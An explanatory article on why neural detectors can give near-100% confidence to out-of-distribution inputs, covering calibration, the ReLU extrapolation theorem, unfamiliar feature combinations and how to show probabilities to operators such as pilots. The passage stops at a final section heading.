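# Saturated confidence scores and what to show operators when a model meets unfamiliar inputs

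## What a detector's confidence score is and who reads it

A neural detector is a computer model that learns from examples to recognise things in an input such as an X-ray, a radar return or a camera frame. Along with its answer, it usually gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which many displays show as a percentage. An operator, such as a pilot, clinician or duty officer, reads the score and must decide what to do. Most inputs resemble the data the model was trained on, and for these the score is a fair guide. A novel input lies outside the range of that training data (the research literature calls it "out-of-distribution", or OOD). The score for a novel input can still be close to 100%, and the operator cannot distinguish it from an equally high score for a familiar input. Designers must therefore choose what to show alongside the score or instead of it.

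### From logit to alert

For every class, that is, every answer on its list, the network computes a logit: a number with no upper or lower limit. If the detector has only one yes-or-no question to settle, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a score:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Logits of 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 give 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, so doubling the logit from 4.6 to 9.2 only raises the score from 99% to 99.99%, which most screens would round to 100%. A score in this range is saturated, meaning that further evidence hardly changes it.

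With n classes to choose from, the usual function is the softmax, which gives class k the score

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose an animal classifier computes logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The softmax scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the confidence score is the largest, 0.936 for cat. The softmax scores always add up to 1, and "none of these" gets a share only if the designers made it a class.

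Many operators never see this number, because the system compares it with a threshold and sounds an alert when the score reaches it. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a miss, and p the probability that the danger is real. The expected harm is p × M without an alert and (1 − p) × F with one, so an alert causes less expected harm whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. These thresholds are correct only if the score really is the probability that the danger is real.

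### Calibration and its limit

Calibration is the usual test of that assumption. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, answers scored p are right with probability p. Of 100 answers scored 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort its answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is called the expected calibration error.

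Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so a score can be perfectly calibrated even when the detector is wrong on every novel input. If a detector gives 10,000 answers a score of 0.99 and 9,900 of them are right, the score is perfectly calibrated. This remains true if 20 of the inputs were novel and the detector got all 20 wrong, as part of the 100 errors. On the 9,980 familiar inputs, it was right 99.2% of the time, slightly more often than its score indicated. Recalibration cannot help, because any formula that uses only the score gives all 10,000 answers the same new value.

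*Beyond calibration* (2022) explains that a calibrated score is the average of the true probabilities over all the inputs that receive it, though people often mistake it for the true probability of each one. The paper constructs a calibrated classifier that uses only two scores, 0.2 and 0.7. Its scores always fall on the correct side of the decision threshold, but they differ from the true probability for every input. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) traces this kind of error to inputs that the model fails to tell apart and therefore averages over. Researchers can often show that the error is at least a certain size, but they have trouble showing that it is no larger. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) describes a stricter standard, "complete calibration", under which the predicted probabilities match the true ones exactly. Counting right and wrong answers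 cannot establish that a model meets this standard, because the counts don't show the true probability for any single input.

Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to check the model come from the same source as the data it will receive in service. If 500 of the next 10,000 inputs scored at 0.99 are novel instead of 20, and the detector again fails on all of them, its accuracy at that score drops to about 94%, while the display still shows 0.99.

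### Three kinds of novel input

Some novel inputs are degraded or altered versions of something familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images but has to work at night. This is called covariate shift. The correct answer is still one of the answers the model can give, and researchers disagree about whether a warning is appropriate. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for novelty detection, class a blurry photograph of a dog as familiar because the model should still recognise the dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count such changes among the shifts a novelty detector might have to find.

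An input can also belong to a class the model has never seen. Li and colleagues imagine a model that has learned only to tell trucks from cars and is given a picture of a dog. If the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some features of the dog, the model may confidently answer "truck". Both of its possible answers are wrong, so getting better at telling trucks from cars would not help. Unseen classes differ in how far they are from the training data, and the far ones are easier to detect. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of bottles and apples as near and pictures of digits or bare textures as far.

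An unfamiliar conjunction, in which every feature is familiar but the combination never occurred in training, is harder to notice. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas and must label a green apple. They define a combination as new if its probability in the training data is zero. They trained more than 5,000 vision models on image sets with certain combinations left out. Almost every model was perfect on the familiar combinations. On the missing ones, ResNet-18, a standard network, got all the attributes right for only 24.7% of the images in CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects.

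Those are laboratory images, with combinations that the experimenters removed on purpose. The gap is smaller in ordinary photographs, but it still exists. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the best-known case, a cow on a beach. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, a model can use grass to identify cows, but this fails when a cow stands somewhere else. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models still rely on such shortcuts. The researchers counted which objects appear together in 117,266 photographs of everyday scenes, then compared how well models recognise the same object when it appears with its usual objects and with unusual ones. Across five families of models, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower with unusual ones. The gap was smaller but still present in larger models, and more pretraining data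 did not reduce it.

The pairs behind these figures are rare but do occur, since a test on real photographs needs some photographs of each pair. Other pairs, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never appear together in the collection, so Gairola and colleagues had to generate artificial scenes to cover them. Collecting more data cannot remove the problem entirely. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) points out that a dataset describing each image by 40 yes-or-no attributes would need more than a trillion images to include every combination once.

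### How to measure the detection of novelty

A novelty detector computes a number for how unlike the training data an input looks, and flags the input when that number passes a threshold. The number can be quite simple. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the confidence score itself and treated a low score as a sign of novelty. Two measures are commonly used to compare such detectors.

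AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *MorphSNN* (2026), a paper on a type of network modelled on nerve cells, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one of the two groups is much more common than the other. This is normal in service, where nearly all inputs are familiar.

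FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and falsely flags the other 5%, then measures the share of novel inputs that it also accepts. Accepted novel inputs are misses, so a lower FPR@95 is better. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported that their method cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and a different image collection as the novel ones.

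The name FPR@95 is misleading because papers disagree about which inputs count as "positive". Liang and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, as do more recent papers such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *MorphSNN* and OpenOOD v1.5 treat novel inputs as positive. OpenOOD v1.5's FPR@95 is therefore a rate of false warnings: the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, but FPR@95 figures that use different conventions can't be compared.

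### The operator's position

The person reading the score usually has little time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment with similar time pressure. In each of 200 missions, an automated aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the 131 student participants had at most 25 seconds to accept the advice or choose the other vehicle. The aid was right 75% of the time. If they had time, participants could check its advice against each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and visibility, and against conditions such as rain along the route. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people whose task demands more than they can process may rely on the system's output without verifying it.

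Operators also have evidence that the detector lacks, though seldom enough to tell whether the detector is right. A clinician can examine the patient, and a pilot can look at the wing for ice. Guo and colleagues recommend that an automated diagnosis system pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. The advice is sensible, but it fails when a novel input gets a saturated score, because the confidence is then high and the system does not hand over control.

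The two errors rarely do equal harm. Recalling a healthy patient for a second scan is unpleasant and uses up an appointment, but overlooking a tumour can be fatal. The designer weighed these harms over thousands of cases when setting the alert threshold, while the operator has to weigh them for a single case and may know facts about it that change the balance.

Overreliance means following a system's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the answer when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, called these failures misuse and disuse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude, since someone may distrust a system and still have to depend on it.

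Some researchers define overreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case only if the person first decided correctly, then switched to wrong advice. This isolates the harm done by the advice because it excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. But it requires a first decision made without the system, which an operator who sees the detector's answer from the start may never make. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure and 20 tested novices, so applying results from this literature to a cockpit or a hospital ward requires some caution.

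Designers have proposed four displays for the operator, alone or in combination. The screen can show the probability, preferably after calibration. It can show a novelty flag, a separate warning that the input looks unlike the training data. It can withhold the answer and leave the decision to the operator, which researchers call abstention. Or it can show ensemble disagreement, the spread among the answers of several models given the same input.

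## Why a detector can be near certain about an input unlike any it has seen

Whether any of these displays can warn the operator depends on what caused the high score. One cause is extrapolation, in which a measurement goes beyond the range of the training data and the network continues a trend it learned inside that range. The other is an unfamiliar conjunction, in which several features that count towards the same answer occur together for a reason absent from the training data. The extrapolation explanation is supported by a mathematical proof. There is less theory about conjunctions, but they matter more for cameras and scanners because their readings have a fixed maximum.

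### The proof for ReLU networks

Many neural networks consist of units that use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each unit applies this function to a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, so for any given input some units are on and the others output 0. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into flat-sided regions, one for each on-off pattern that can occur. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions may be huge but is finite.

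*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this property to prove a theorem about confidence scores. If all the values of almost any input x are multiplied by a factor α, the softmax score of one class approaches 1 as α grows. A large enough α therefore brings the score to any level below 1, such as 99.99%. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein et al. can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

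The proof follows the scaled input αx outward along a ray. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class k is

zₖ = α × sₖ + aₖ

where the slope sₖ and the intercept aₖ are constants. One class, m, has the steepest slope. (Exact ties occur only in exceptional directions, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input.) Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(zₘ) gives the score of class m:

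pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(sₘ − sₖ) + aₖ − aₘ))

The sum runs over all the other classes. Every difference sₘ − sₖ is positive, so each exponential shrinks towards 0 as α grows, and the score approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have equal intercepts, and one logit gains 0.5 on the other for each unit of α. The score is 0.73 at α = 2, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. It rises this way whether or not the answer is right. The winning class is the one whose logit rises fastest in the last region, which may contain no training examples.

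Hein and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained on four image collections. For each network, they generated 10,000 images of random pixel values and multiplied the values in each image until the network's score reached 99.9%. Every image reached that score. The median factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, 1.5 for the MNIST (handwritten digits) network and 28.1 for the SVHN (photographs of house numbers) network.

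Rescaling the scores cannot solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides every logit by a constant T before applying the softmax. With T = 10 in the two-class example, α must be ten times larger to give the same score, but the score still approaches 1 as α grows. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers also misses these inputs.

Unlike a ReLU network, a radial basis function (RBF) network gives low confidence scores far from its training data. It compares the input with stored training examples, and each example's influence falls off as exp(−γ × distance²), where γ sets how quickly. Far from all the examples, every influence is close to 0, so the logits are too, and each of K classes gets a score near 1/K, or about 10% with ten classes. Hein and colleagues also proved this, with a formula for how far away the input has to be. They concluded that high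 confidence far from the data comes from the ReLU architecture, and they called a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

### Bounded and unbounded measurements

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum value and multiplying an image by a large enough factor would exceed it. On real images the effect is milder. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues gave its familiar test images a mean top score of 0.949, and gave house numbers, which fit none of its ten classes, a mean of 0.80. With a mean of 0.80, many individual scores could still be above 0.99.

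Some images with legal pixel values do get saturated scores, however. The researchers took noise images they had scaled up to a score of 99.9% and clipped every excessive pixel value to the maximum. At a scaling factor of 8.1, this leaves almost nine in ten pixels at full brightness. The CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of these images a score above 95%. The researchers also searched near ordinary noise images for the highest score. This raised the mean top score to 1.000, although the resulting images looked nothing like the training data. An operator is unlikely to meet either kind of image by accident, but a stuck or overexposed sensor might produce something similar to the clipped images.

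Many detectors take measurements that have no firm upper limit, or that a fault can push past their limit. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used intensive-care records to train models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and checked whether the models became less certain. They repeated this with 100 different features for each factor. As the factor grew, most models became more certain, and the AUROC for telling corrupted records from genuine ones fell well below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. Temperature scaling did not prevent this. A value entered in the wrong unit could therefore raise the confidence shown to a clinician.

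Four of the methods did not follow the trend. Two of them, an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis, model the patient data themselves instead of predicting deaths. The other two were special ways of training a predictor, and one of these was much worse than the rest at predicting deaths. *Know Your Limits* (2020), a later theoretical paper, covers the common case of ReLU classifiers combined with widely used uncertainty measures. It proves, under mild assumptions, that their uncertainty settles at a fixed level on novel inputs, so moving an input still further from the data produces no further warning.

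The extrapolation argument is weaker for newer architectures such as transformers, which typically use layer normalisation. This step shifts and rescales the numbers inside a layer so that they always have the same mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. Without the step, the output can grow without limit for some training sets. In small experiments with two layers of 128 units, the outputs of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

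This result holds for networks trained to minimise squared error, whereas classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy loss. Even with a limit on the logits, the score can come very close to 1. For example, a two-class detector with its logit capped at 10 can still give a score of 0.99995. Layer normalisation can stop a faulty reading from raising the logit indefinitely, but a moderately high logit is enough to mislead an operator.

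### Retraining on noise

Hein and colleagues held that only a change of architecture could remove the problem, but they proposed two training methods to reduce it. The first, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the network for giving any class a high score on them. The second, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), searches around each noise image for the variant with the highest score and trains on that variant. The table gives the mean top scores of the CIFAR-10 network.

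| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other object classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise the score | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither method reduced accuracy on familiar images. Both greatly lowered scores on house numbers, though neither used them in training. But scores on CIFAR-100 and classrooms, which look more like the familiar photographs, barely changed. ACET also raised the median scaling factor only from 8.1 to 45.3, so scores still saturate further out, as the theorem implies.

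Later methods use other stand-ins for novel inputs, such as blends of two classes or images from unrelated collections. According to *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026), researchers still mostly choose these stand-ins by rules of thumb, without targeting the regions where overconfident answers are most likely. Nobody can list in advance everything a detector will meet, and the results on CIFAR-100 suggest that training on obviously strange inputs helps little with subtly strange ones.

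### A fire detector and a cloud of steam

A small invented example shows how a detector can reach a saturated score without any extreme measurement. Suppose a camera system measures brightness, flicker and haze, each on a scale from 0 to 1 in normal conditions, and computes

logit = −6 + 4 × (brightness + flicker + haze)

The sigmoid function turns this logit into a score for fire. An empty scene scores 0.0025. One cue at full strength gives 0.12, two give 0.88 and three give 0.9975. Each full cue adds 4 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of a fire by about 55. Three cues move the odds from about 400 to 1 against to about 400 to 1 in favour.

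This is reasonable for the dry warehouse where the designers collected their training data. Lamps there are bright, worn tubes flicker and dust causes haze, but only a fire is bright, flickering and hazy at once. Suppose the system is then installed in a factory where a steam pipe leaks beside a window. Sunlight makes the steam bright, the steam's drift makes the light flicker, and the cloud blurs whatever is behind it. All three cues are at 1 and the detector reports 0.9975, which a display in whole percentages shows as 100%. The formula counts the cues as three separate pieces of evidence for fire, but all three come from sunlit steam.

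Training could not have corrected this, because it changes the weights only in response to errors on the training examples. Every training example with all three cues was a fire, so a score near 1 for this combination was always right.

A humidity sensor would distinguish steam from smoke. Suppose the system has one, and that it read 0 throughout the warehouse recordings. Each training example changes the humidity weight in proportion to the error in the score multiplied by the humidity reading. Because the reading was always 0, a weight that started at 0 stayed at 0. In the factory the sensor reads 1, but the network multiplies this by 0, so the logit remains 6.

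A humidity weight of −12 would have reduced the logit to −6 and the score to 0.0025. But weights of −12, 0 and +12 all produce the same scores in the warehouse, so the training data give no reason to prefer one to another. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point more generally: when test inputs combine familiar parts in unseen ways, models that combine the parts correctly and models that do not may fit the training data equally well. Adding a single recording of steam, labelled "no fire", to the training data would have pushed the humidity weight down.

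The same detector can also make errors by extrapolating. Sun shining straight into the lens could push the brightness reading to 3, three times its usual maximum. With flicker and haze at 1, the logit would then be 14 and the score 0.999999. With flicker and haze at 0, the logit would be 6 and the score 0.9975, the same as for a real fire. Capping all readings at 1 would lower this last score to 0.12 and prevent the error. The cap would not prevent the steam error, because the steam's readings are all normal.

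### Features that training discards

The fire detector at least receives a humidity reading, but a deep network learns its own features from raw pixels and may never compute the one that would reveal a novel input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes this problem in networks trained on a single domain, where all the classes share one visual context, such as the same type of sensor. The features that mark this context are the same for every class, so cross-entropy provides no gradient to preserve them, and training keeps only the directions that separate the classes.

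In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all training examples of a class end up at a single point in the network's feature space. With 10 classes and 512 features, only 9 of the 512 dimensions vary. A novel input may differ from the training data along any of the other 503, but the network discards those differences. The paper calls this geometry optimal for classification but catastrophic for detecting novelty.

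In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove under idealised conditions that when all training examples come from one domain, the best possible representation contains no information about the domain. They treat an input as two independent parts, features that determine its class and features that reveal its domain. Training, in their model, rewards each bit of information the network keeps about the label and penalises each bit it keeps about the input. Information about the domain is penalised like any other, but it earns no reward because the domain is the same in every training example. They give the example of a model that might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it has learned to ignore colour.

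Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly. They extend the argument to partial compression and find some experimental support. A network they fine-tuned on single-domain collections had an FPR@95 of 38.9% on images from other domains, against 0.9% for a different, broadly pretrained network that they left unchanged. The networks differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of single-domain training. The unchanged network did badly at detecting new classes within the domain, because it lacked the features that tell those classes apart.

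If the network has discarded the difference between steam and smoke, neither the confidence score nor a novelty flag computed from the network's final features can show operators that difference.

### What happens with unseen combinations

*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar parts. It used computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, each a unique combination of five parts. The researchers left ten classes at a time out of training but kept every type of beak, wing and tail in it. One of the models, a concept bottleneck model, first identifies the type of each part and then looks up the class in a table that is correct by construction. On birds from the missing classes, the parts it reported matched exactly one class in 46% of images, and that class was wrong 93% of the time. Confidence scores did not help identify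 the errors, since 93% of answers were also wrong in the half of the images with the highest scores.

The model failed because it misidentified the parts. On familiar classes it identified each type of part correctly in 94% to 99% of cases, but on the missing classes it identified only 26% of tails correctly. It processed the whole image and inferred some parts from others, so a familiar beak led it to report the tail that usually came with that beak. In 75% of its errors, it reported a part that often accompanied another part in training, compared with 60% expected by chance. Inferring parts this way explains some of the failures but clearly not all of them.

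When Ngo and colleagues gave separate models a cropped view of each part, only 0.4% of the classes the system named were wrong, though it named a class for only 52% of the images. The improvement carried over only partly to real photographs. On unseen types of traffic sign, cropping reduced the share of wrong answers from 99.8% to 67%, and most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms.

These failures differ from the one in the fire detector, which measures all three cues correctly and then gives the wrong answer. The bird model turns the unfamiliar combination into a familiar one before it computes the class, so an operator who asked to see its reasons would get a list of parts that all match the wrong answer.

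Software that reads text in photographs makes a similar error. In *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, Zhang (2026) sorted test images by how rare the word was and how rare its three-letter sequences were. PARSeq, a leading text reader, was right on 99.1% of words in the middle of both scales but on only 85.2% of rare words with rare letter sequences. Rare sequences lowered accuracy by 7.6 points in rare words but by only 0.1 points in common ones. Many errors replaced the word with a more familiar one, as when the program read the misspelling "VEICHLES" on a sign as "VEHICLES". Another text reader did no better on these words in a version six times as large.

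PARSeq's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.93 for the rare combinations and 0.89 for the middle group. The difference is weak evidence, since a model that is right 99.1% of the time makes few errors to average. Still, 0.93 is a high average for wrong answers on words that were only rare.

### Why many novel inputs score lower

Many novel inputs get lower confidence scores than familiar inputs do. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that treating low confidence as a sign of novelty gives an AUROC of 75% to 99% on standard image tests. Methods designed to detect novel inputs typically add only 1 to 5 points. The researchers attribute the success of plain confidence to two properties of trained networks.

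The arrangement of the classes can help keep confidence low on unfamiliar inputs. In the final layer, each class has a direction, and training tends to spread these directions evenly and push the examples of each class far out along its own. An input has to line up with one of the directions to get a high score, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three classes of digits with the final directions fixed in advance. All the networks classified about 99% of familiar digits correctly. The AUROC for recognising pictures of clothes as novel was 98.9% with evenly spread directions, but between 69.5% and 73.6% with three deliberately poor arrangements.

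The other property is that a deep network acts as a filter. Its later layers respond to the features that distinguish the training classes, and a novel input usually contains few of them or has them in odd combinations. Pearce and colleagues generated 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels and looked at the ones that a digit classifier scored highest. Although noisy, they all had features that recalled digits. The paper sums up the two properties in a simplified formula for K classes:

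confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−r × (1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here r is the strength of the final features, and c, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well their pattern matches the closest class. With ten classes, an input with r = 10 and a perfect match (c = 1) gets a confidence score of 0.9999. Reducing r to 5 lowers the score to 0.97, and also reducing c to 0.5 lowers it to 0.70.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) independently reached a similar explanation in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They propose that logit-based detectors succeed by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those six classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images from the other four about 6. In a second experiment, they blurred the objects in photographs to find which features depended on the object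 and not on its background. For 857 images of unseen objects, the loss of features that normally signal a known object accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

If a low score means missing features, as it does under this hypothesis, then hiding part of a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring familiar objects did reduce the AUROC for telling them from novel ones, from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on extra classes should make novel objects easier to detect, since a network needs more specific features to separate more classes. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class network raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. In the fire detector, adding "steam" as a class would likewise have made the humidity reading useful during training.

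Weaker features also affect the answer predictably. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the outputs came to a constant, the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data. The researchers found that the signals from novel inputs shrink as they pass through the layers, until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. They found exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network.

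This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, even though it looks like the opposite, because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Multiplying an input by a large factor strengthens the features it activates. Rotating a digit or turning a photograph into a sketch keeps the values in their normal range and tends to weaken the learned features.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contribute when confidence fails. With ordinary training on five image collections, the average AUROC was 88.4%, which is 11.6 points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 of those points to extrapolation and overlap between training classes, and 7.4 to novel inputs that produce the same final features as familiar ones. The split was 9.7 and 1.5 points for a network trained on pictures of clothes, but 2.0 and 17.5 for one trained on CIFAR-100. The 7.4 figure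 may be too high, because the method also attributes to shared features any errors caused by weaknesses in the statistical model that the researchers fitted to the final features.

AUROC is limited here because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every familiar image scored 0.9999 and every novel one 0.998, the AUROC would be 100%, but a display rounded to whole percentages would show every score as 100%. The findings of Pearce and colleagues mean that the score contains information about novelty, but an operator may not be able to see it.

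### When to expect a saturated score

A novel input usually gets a lower confidence score if it contains little of what the network learned to look for. Benchmarks typically test this kind of input, often by training a network on one collection of images and then showing it an unrelated one. Pearce and colleagues caution that confidence may be less effective for detecting other kinds of novelty.

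Saturation is more likely when the novel input has the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer predict that a picture containing both a familiar object and an unknown one will get a high score, because the familiar object activates all the features the network learned for its class, and the unknown one will go undetected. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to confuse new classes with the trained ones they closely resemble, and does so with high confidence. The steam in the factory is another example. Its features are as strong as those of a fire and in the same proportions, so neither of the two properties that Pearce and colleagues describe would lower its score.

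Extrapolation is the main worry for detectors that take readings without a fixed limit, especially ReLU networks without layer normalisation. Detectors that use hospital records, vibration levels or radar returns are more exposed than those that use photographs. Designers of these detectors can add a simple check that compares each reading with its range in the training data before it reaches the network.

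Large pretrained networks offer some protection, since they have learned features for many purposes. In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network separately on each of five image collections (satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves) and tested each version on the other four. The average AUROC of the confidence score was at least 99%, and hardly any novel inputs shared final features with familiar ones. The test was easy, though, because the collections are very different from one another. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined a harder setting, labelling every pixel of an image. It found that a standard classifier using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, was overconfident even where those features were very different from the training data.

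Even when the score falls, the operator of an alarm system may not get a useful signal. If a network's output drifts towards the class shares in its training data, its scores will show uncertainty only if those shares are fairly even. *CCD* (2026), a paper on models for data in tables, likewise predicts that an unknown class far from the known examples will get a confidence near the prior, which is the score the model would give without seeing the input. With ten equally common classes, the prior is 10% for each. But if only 1 training example in 400 was a fire, the prior is 0.25% for "fire" and 99.75% for "no fire". The invented detector would give exactly these scores to a new kind of fire that produced none of the three cues, and no alarm would sound.

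## The case for showing operators the probability

Most of a detector's inputs are familiar, and for these a calibrated probability is more useful to the operator than an alert alone. Without it, operators often know only an average, such as "right 70% of the time", which cannot help them decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) partly blame this lack of case-by-case information for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it.

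A probability can also be combined with what the operator sees. Suppose an icing detector warns a pilot of ice, but the pilot looks at the wing and sees none. Ice can be hard to see, so this does not settle the matter. Suppose a wing looks clean five times as often without dangerous ice as with it. By Bayes' rule, the pilot should then divide the odds of ice by 5:

odds after looking = odds from the detector × 1/5

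If the detector gave a probability of 97%, the odds fall from 97:3 to about 6.5:1, or 87%. If it gave 70%, they fall from 7:3 to about 0.47:1, or 32%. A pilot who knows only that 70% of warnings are correct would arrive at 32% in both cases. The calculation assumes that whatever misleads the detector does not also mislead the pilot's eyes.

The pilot can then weigh the harm of an unnecessary response (F) against the harm of missing ice (M) on this flight, and respond if the probability of ice is above F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the pilot should respond at 87% but not at 32%. If missing the ice would be four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the pilot should respond at both probabilities.

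### Pilots with an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter tested the idea with an aid from the Smart Icing System project. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who led the project, explain that ice affects an aircraft's performance and control in ways that are hard to sense. Icing sensors at the time mainly detected the ice itself, so pilots had no direct information about its effect.

The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence. In a doctoral dissertation on similar displays, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, Spain (2009) gives the overall reliability as 70% and the updated levels as 89%, 50% and 25%. In another dissertation, *Preventing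 Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) adds that the display covered the current trial and the previous four.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, in which the aircraft loses lift. When their first response to the ice did not work, they were more likely to reverse it, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They also followed the aid more often when they should not have, especially when workload was high.

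The aid's accuracy varied unusually widely, which made the display easy to use. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the aid's advice was right 89% of the time at high confidence but only 25% of the time at low confidence. With only two possible answers, a pilot who always rejected the low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time. Pilots commonly reported doing this, even though some of that advice was correct. Operators would not gain from the same strategy with a detector that is still right 60% of the time when its confidence is low.

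The experiment also did not establish how much attention the display takes. The pilots had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and all of them missed it every time. McGuirl and Sarter concluded that the display added no burden. Price objects that the test could not show a difference between the groups because everyone failed it. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence for showing the probability, because it tested experienced pilots on a realistic task, while most of the other experiments tested students.

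### Which percentage to show

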